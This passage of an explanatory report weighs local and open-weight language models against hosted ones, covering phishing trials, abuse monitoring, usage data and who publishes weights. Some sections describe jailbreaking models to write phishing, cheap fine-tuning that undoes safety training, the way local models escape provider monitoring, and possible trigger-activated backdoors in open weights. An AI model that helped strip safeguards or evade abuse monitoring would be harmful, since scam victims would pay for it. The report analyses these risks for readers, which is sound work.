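In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked on a link. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the trial shows that AI-written phishing can work, but not that it works better than phishing written by people.

A much larger trial did make that comparison. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Local open-weight models wrote personalised emails from public information about each person. Other employees received a generic email, and 100 received one that a researcher had spent seven minutes preparing for them.

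| Email | People it was sent to | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by local models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

AI made no real difference to generic phishing, but personalising emails with AI seems to have raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it almost tripled the rate, which is probably too high because they compare groups that may behave differently. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The lower estimate comes from comparing personalised emails with generic ones sent to 600 people who did have public information, whose click rates averaged roughly 5% to 7%.

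The result is still worrying because each personalised email cost only about three cents. The employees knew a test was coming, which probably made them more careful. The university's commercial spam filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested them on it.

Czybik and colleagues say that the sender names could have given away the emails in the trial, because the same names were used repeatedly. A university-wide filter can detect this repetition, but a filter in one inbox has only one of the emails to check. But the emails relied on a little public information about each person, and a personal model that had processed all of the recipient's correspondence might detect details that didn't fit.

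Personal details seem to matter more than good prose in phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares real phishing emails with AI-written ones based on people's social media posts. The AI-written emails scored 75% to 92% for personalisation, and the real ones 8.6%. The paper attributes most of this advantage to the posts rather than the model's fluency. A stolen personal model would therefore help a scammer, who could use it to write to the owner's friends in her voice about things they had really discussed.

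### Bans, and models that nobody watches

A hosted provider can look for abuse across all its accounts and close the abusive ones. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI reports having disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and Anthropic describes similar work. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and a count of bans doesn't show how many scammers moved to another model. Still, a local model has no provider who could notice, for example, that someone is writing the same fake bank warning in twelve languages.

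This kind of monitoring depends on the access that privacy advocates object to. If OpenAI's systems can read a scammer's prompts, they can also read the kidney letter. Encrypted hosting has the same drawback as local models, since a host that can't read its customers' text can't find scams in it. The host can still notice when an account sends an unusual number of requests.

The threat of a ban probably makes some attackers settle for weaker models. Czybik and colleagues used local models partly because they assumed a real attacker would not want a provider to notice them. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did. But the local models were good enough, and all of them would fit on a gaming graphics card, since the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

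In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that hacking software is now widely available along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning concerns break-ins to computer networks, not spam. The resellers provide illicit access to hosted models, so closing off open-weight models wouldn't stop all of these attacks. The NCSC also said ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

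Hosted services aren't good at stopping ordinary spam either, because much of it looks harmless. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The llama is out of the bag* made this point in 2023 about students' essays and pages written to fool search engines. The people who produce these want to save time or make money, and OpenAI can't refuse everyone who asks for an essay or a web page. The AI-written generic email in the German trial, for example, was only an invitation to a survey.

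### Can misuse be made too expensive?

Raffel worries more about malicious use than about how hard local models are to set up. He thinks language models could plausibly help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Open-weight models lack the separate filters that hosted services use to block dangerous requests, and anyone can retrain them to stop refusing.

He wants research on safeguards that survive retraining, and doesn't conclude that companies should keep all models closed. His own laboratory has started to work on such safeguards. He aims to make removing them take so much computing that misuse isn't worth the money, though he doesn't expect perfect protection.

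*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* reported in 2023 that adapter training costing less than $200 was enough to undo the safeguards of a large open-weight model. Newer models may be harder to retrain this way, but the 2026 experiments in which 100 harmless examples weakened refusals suggest that safeguards are still fragile.

Even a high cost of removing safeguards may not deter people for long, because only one person has to pay it. Once that person publishes the new weights, everyone else can download them, and some people already publish models without refusals. If removal cost $1 million, spreading that over 100 million scam emails would add one cent to each. Raffel's remedy therefore seems more promising for rare and extreme crimes, where few people would pay and those who did might keep the model to themselves. It would do little about spam, since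 spammers can usually get what they want from a model that still has its safeguards.

### What one more owner changes

Open weights are public, so a spammer who wants a local model can already get one. If the woman with the kidney letter moves from ChatGPT to Muse Glimmer, that neither helps nor hinders him, and OpenAI can keep banning scammers.

If millions of people switched to local models, companies might release more capable open-weight models to meet the demand, and spammers could download those too. But companies have other reasons to release models, and it is hard to say how much difference home users would make.

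An owner who carelessly leaves her model server open to the internet can help spammers more directly, because they can use her graphics card and electricity to generate emails.

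## Usage data, surveys and accounts from people who tried it

Nobody knows how many people run a language model at home, because a downloaded model can run offline, where its use can't be counted. The figures people quote are mostly for downloads, or for the use of open-weight models in data centres. They suggest that local models still interest mainly programmers, while open-weight models on companies' servers have become very popular.

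### Downloads and developer surveys

Meta announced in March 2025 that its open-weight Llama models had reached a billion downloads. Many of these were surely repeat downloads or downloads by machines. A company that starts 1,000 rented servers a day, each of which downloads the same file, adds 30,000 downloads a month without adding a user. The count can also understate the number of users, since a university can download a model once and share it with all its staff.

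In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 21,329 software developers answered a question about newer technologies, and 15.4% of them wanted to work with Ollama, a program for running local models, in the coming year. This figure measures interest rather than actual use. Of those who had already used Ollama regularly, 59.9% wanted to continue.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level as the most used model providers, with Google a distant third. Respondents' favourite coding agents were Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%), which most people presumably use with hosted models.

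Open-weight models do much better in a survey that SlashData, a research firm, ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Among developers who were adding AI to their own apps, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But a developer who uses Qwen through a hosting company counts as a user of open models, so the 79% doesn't measure local use.

Among these developers, 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. The gap was one percentage point at small businesses (53% and 54%) and 16 points at big companies (57% and 73%). According to SlashData, developers struggle to deploy, scale and maintain open models. So even professionals run into the upkeep problem that Haldar and Marlinspike describe.

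"Self-hosted" can be misleading too. BriefGlance's *AI's Reality Check* (2026) reports that Qwen has overtaken Llama as the most widely deployed self-hosted model, but the data come from Runpod, a firm that rents out graphics cards in data centres. In a 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data, 30% of respondents ran AI "on-premise", which usually means in an employer's building.

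### Why do people pay more for closed models?

The best data on which models people use come from OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that a customer can switch models by changing one string of text. OpenRouter's records don't include local use, but they show whether people choose open-weight models when somebody else does the maintenance.

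Most people didn't try local, personally trained language models in 2025. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025.

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 21% | 79% |
| Share of revenue | 4% | 96% |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.23 | $1.86 |
| Score on hard science questions, relative to closed models | 90% | 100% |

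A 10% gap in quality might justify a higher price, so Nagle and Yue also compared models with similar prices and test scores. Customers used open models 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones. For instance, the open-weight Qwen3-235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

They then estimated how much money this wasted. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. If they found one, they simulated moving all the closed model's use to it. The average price fell by about 70% and scores rose by about 14%. Applying the same percentage price cut to an estimated $35.1 billion world market gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year.

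That figure is very rough. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and its customers probably like trying new models more than most people do. Some of them could have saved money by moving to a cheaper *closed* model instead. The simulation also measures quality only by benchmark scores, although developers often tune open models to do well on public benchmarks. Nagle and Yue suggest other reasons for staying with closed models, including the cost of switching, trust in a brand and distrust of foreign models, but they can't separate these with their data.

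Low prices do seem to attract surprisingly few customers. Comparing models on OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026) finds that a price 10% lower goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. (This compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper.)

In a 2026 snapshot by the investor Tunguz, open-weight models produced 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, more than three times their average share in Nagle and Yue's study. Part of this increase may be temporary, since Tunguz notes that use surges when developers test a new release. Revenue probably shifted less than usage. If open models still cost between an eighth and a sixth as much as closed ones, closed models would have kept roughly three-quarters of the revenue.

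These customers have taken up open weights without taking up local models, so their text still goes to a host.

### Worried people who use the services anyway

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of Americans who had heard of AI expected companies to use it on people's information in ways people wouldn't be comfortable with, and 56% of all Americans said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. Even so, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

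Those figures describe different groups of people, so they can't show that the people who worry are also the users. An older experiment by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker compared what the same people said and did. They asked MIT students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students pizza in return. Students who got the offer gave fewer fake addresses, and how much they had said they cared about privacy made little difference.

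People often choose privacy when it's free and easy, which suggests that they mean what they tell pollsters. In 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people who saw the question refused. Refusing took one tap, while moving from ChatGPT to a good local model takes a suitable computer and perhaps a weekend. The woman with the kidney letter can sincerely dislike the idea of a contractor reading it and still decide that preventing that isn't worth $6,000. If price and effort are what put people off, a local model that comes with the phone will attract far more people than one they have to install, whatever happens to public opinion.

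### Two enthusiasts and their home set-ups

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has the skill, money and motivation that most people lack. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) treats privacy as non-negotiable and tries to do everything on his own machines. He tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 on three computers and measured their speed in tokens per second.

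| Computer | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an RTX 5090 and 24 GB of graphics memory | 90 | Doesn't fit |
| Laptop with an AMD chip and 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

He finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to use. The two machines with 128 gigabytes can hold the larger model but run it too slowly for him, so he works with the smaller one. Ollama couldn't fit even that model onto his graphics card, so he had to switch to another program, llama-server.

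Most of his effort went into limiting what the model can do. He usually runs it in a sandbox, where it can open only the files in one folder and any others he has approved. A small program he wrote lets it read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but he has to approve any message to someone else in a window that appears. He recommends the same arrangement for cryptocurrency, perhaps allowing up to $100 a day without approval. He doesn't train the model on his messages but gives it written instructions and lets it search his files, so by the strict definition it isn't a personal model.

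Search queries reveal a lot about a person to the search engine, so Buterin also keeps a large folder of reference material on his own disk. When the model searches the web, his queries still go to outside servers, and he hadn't yet found time to route them through an anonymising network.

His biggest compromise is in programming. The local model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake at the first attempt, but failed repeatedly at a difficult piece of cryptographic code. He tried to write the code by hand, then sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He concludes that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most. For these tasks, he would like a local model to manage the work, remove private details from a question, and send it to a stronger hosted model without revealing who is asking.

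He also pointed Claude Code at his local model to check that this works, so a survey respondent who answers "Claude Code" may not be using Claude.

The political scientist Thomas Hegghammer had a practical reason to want a local model, since his research involves jihadist propaganda. In *Are local LLMs worth it?* (2026), he reports that he spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024 and now considers the effort "a bit of a failure". He thinks his best local model, Qwen3.8-27B, is stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and can probably do 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents. But he can't always tell in advance whether it can do a given task, and he hesitates to use it for important tasks when he is in a hurry.

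This explains why a user might abandon a local model that is good enough most of the time. Suppose it fails at three of ten tasks. If he could predict which three, he would send them elsewhere and run the other seven locally. Since he can't, he has to check all ten answers, and using the hosted model starts to look like less work.

Hegghammer now does almost everything with a large open-weight model from DeepSeek, which he rents from a hosting company. He says such models are 3 to 6 months behind the leading models and cost a tenth to a twentieth as much. Running the biggest ones himself would take £30,000 to £40,000 of equipment.

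Neither man is typical, and two accounts can't show how often people give up. People who quietly succeed or who fail on the first evening may not write about it. But Buterin is an expert with a good laptop, so lack of skill doesn't explain why he sent his hardest problem to Claude. The problem was also unusually hard. He says laptop models already summarise and translate well, even on much weaker machines than his, and explaining a hospital letter is closer to those tasks than to cryptography.

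He advises people who can't afford such a laptop to buy one machine with a group of friends and connect to it remotely. That would be cheaper and would bring back a little of the batching that makes data centres efficient. However, the friend who looks after the machine could probably read everyone's letters.

### What became of Workshop Labs

Unlike most writers on personal models, Drago and Laine founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build them. It advertised "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Its product, Garden, would learn a customer's voice and subjects from her data and update itself from new emails, documents and calendar events. The company chose encrypted hosting over home machines and built Silo to provide it.

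Built In's *Workshop Labs* lists five employees at the company. Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines Lab in April 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026). Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion the year before, Fortune (2026) reports. Its founder, Mira Murati, used to work at OpenAI.

A small company can join a big one because customers are scarce, because computing is expensive, or because the big one likes its work, so this doesn't prove that nobody wanted personal models. The two companies' aims also overlap. Thinking Machines Lab complains that AI systems are hard for people to adapt to their own needs and values, which is close to Drago and Laine's view.

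Companies, rather than individuals, may do the adapting. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines is betting that enterprises will prefer a model they can make their own over the smartest general one. Raffel wants Colin to own the Colin model, but an employer could use the same tools to build its own version, and companies have more money to spend on them.

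### Who publishes the weights

Anyone who wants a personal model depends on someone else choosing to publish a base model. In 2025 the strongest base models came from very few companies. Nagle and Yue name the six open models that most outclassed popular closed ones on price and test scores. Five were Chinese, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the sixth was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that Chinese models now account for more than half of OpenRouter's usage.

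Three later releases widen the choice. Thinking Machines published Inkling in July 2026. According to Fortune, it could fill a gap in the United States, which had fallen behind China in open models. In October the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presents it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

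These releases help businesses that can't or won't use Chinese models a good deal, but they help someone with a gaming computer less. Mistral's trillion weights would take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. Models that fit on one graphics card already came from more varied sources, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

The new suppliers also aren't fully independent of the old ones. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, but partly on data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had stopped publishing a year earlier, Thinking Machines would have had to find that data elsewhere.

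### Has control just moved upstream?

A sceptic could say that local models only move central control to an earlier stage. Users decide what happens to the text they enter, but a few companies have already decided which languages the model handles well, which sources it was trained on, and what it refuses to discuss. Buterin worries about something worse, a hidden mechanism that makes a model act in its maker's interests when a certain trigger appears. He points out that almost all open-weight models come without the data and code outsiders would need to check how they were trained.

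Owners can reverse some of these decisions. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when people ran it on their own computers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the result. With a closed model, only its maker could have done that. But people already knew about R1's censorship. Owners can't remove a bias that nobody has noticed, and few home users could do the retraining themselves.

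Companies can also stop publishing model weights, or publish only those of their weaker models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but withheld those of GPT-5, which it released two days later.

Advocates reasonably reply that nobody can recall a downloaded model. If every company stopped publishing tomorrow, Muse Glimmer would still explain hospital letters as well as it does today. The reply is weaker for people in a competition, such as Colin, who would be competing for his job using an ageing model. With no new releases, the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models would grow to 16 months after a year.

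Raffel proposes public funding, because companies publish weights when it suits their business, while a publicly funded laboratory could be set up to publish them. Small projects of this kind already exist. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and methods. A month earlier, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build fully open models for science.

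The sums are small for the industry, since Thinking Machines raised 13 times as much before it released a product. Still, public funding could be good value. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models already save their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, compared with the cheapest closed models of at least equal quality. Even the lower figure is more than twice the American grant. A public model would produce such savings only if it were good enough for people to choose, and Apertus was well behind the best Chinese models when it came out.

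A government that funds a model might also want a say in what goes into it. Publishing the training data, as the Swiss group did, at least lets outsiders check for this. A later government could also cut the funding, so Raffel's plan would need several funders, preferably in different countries.
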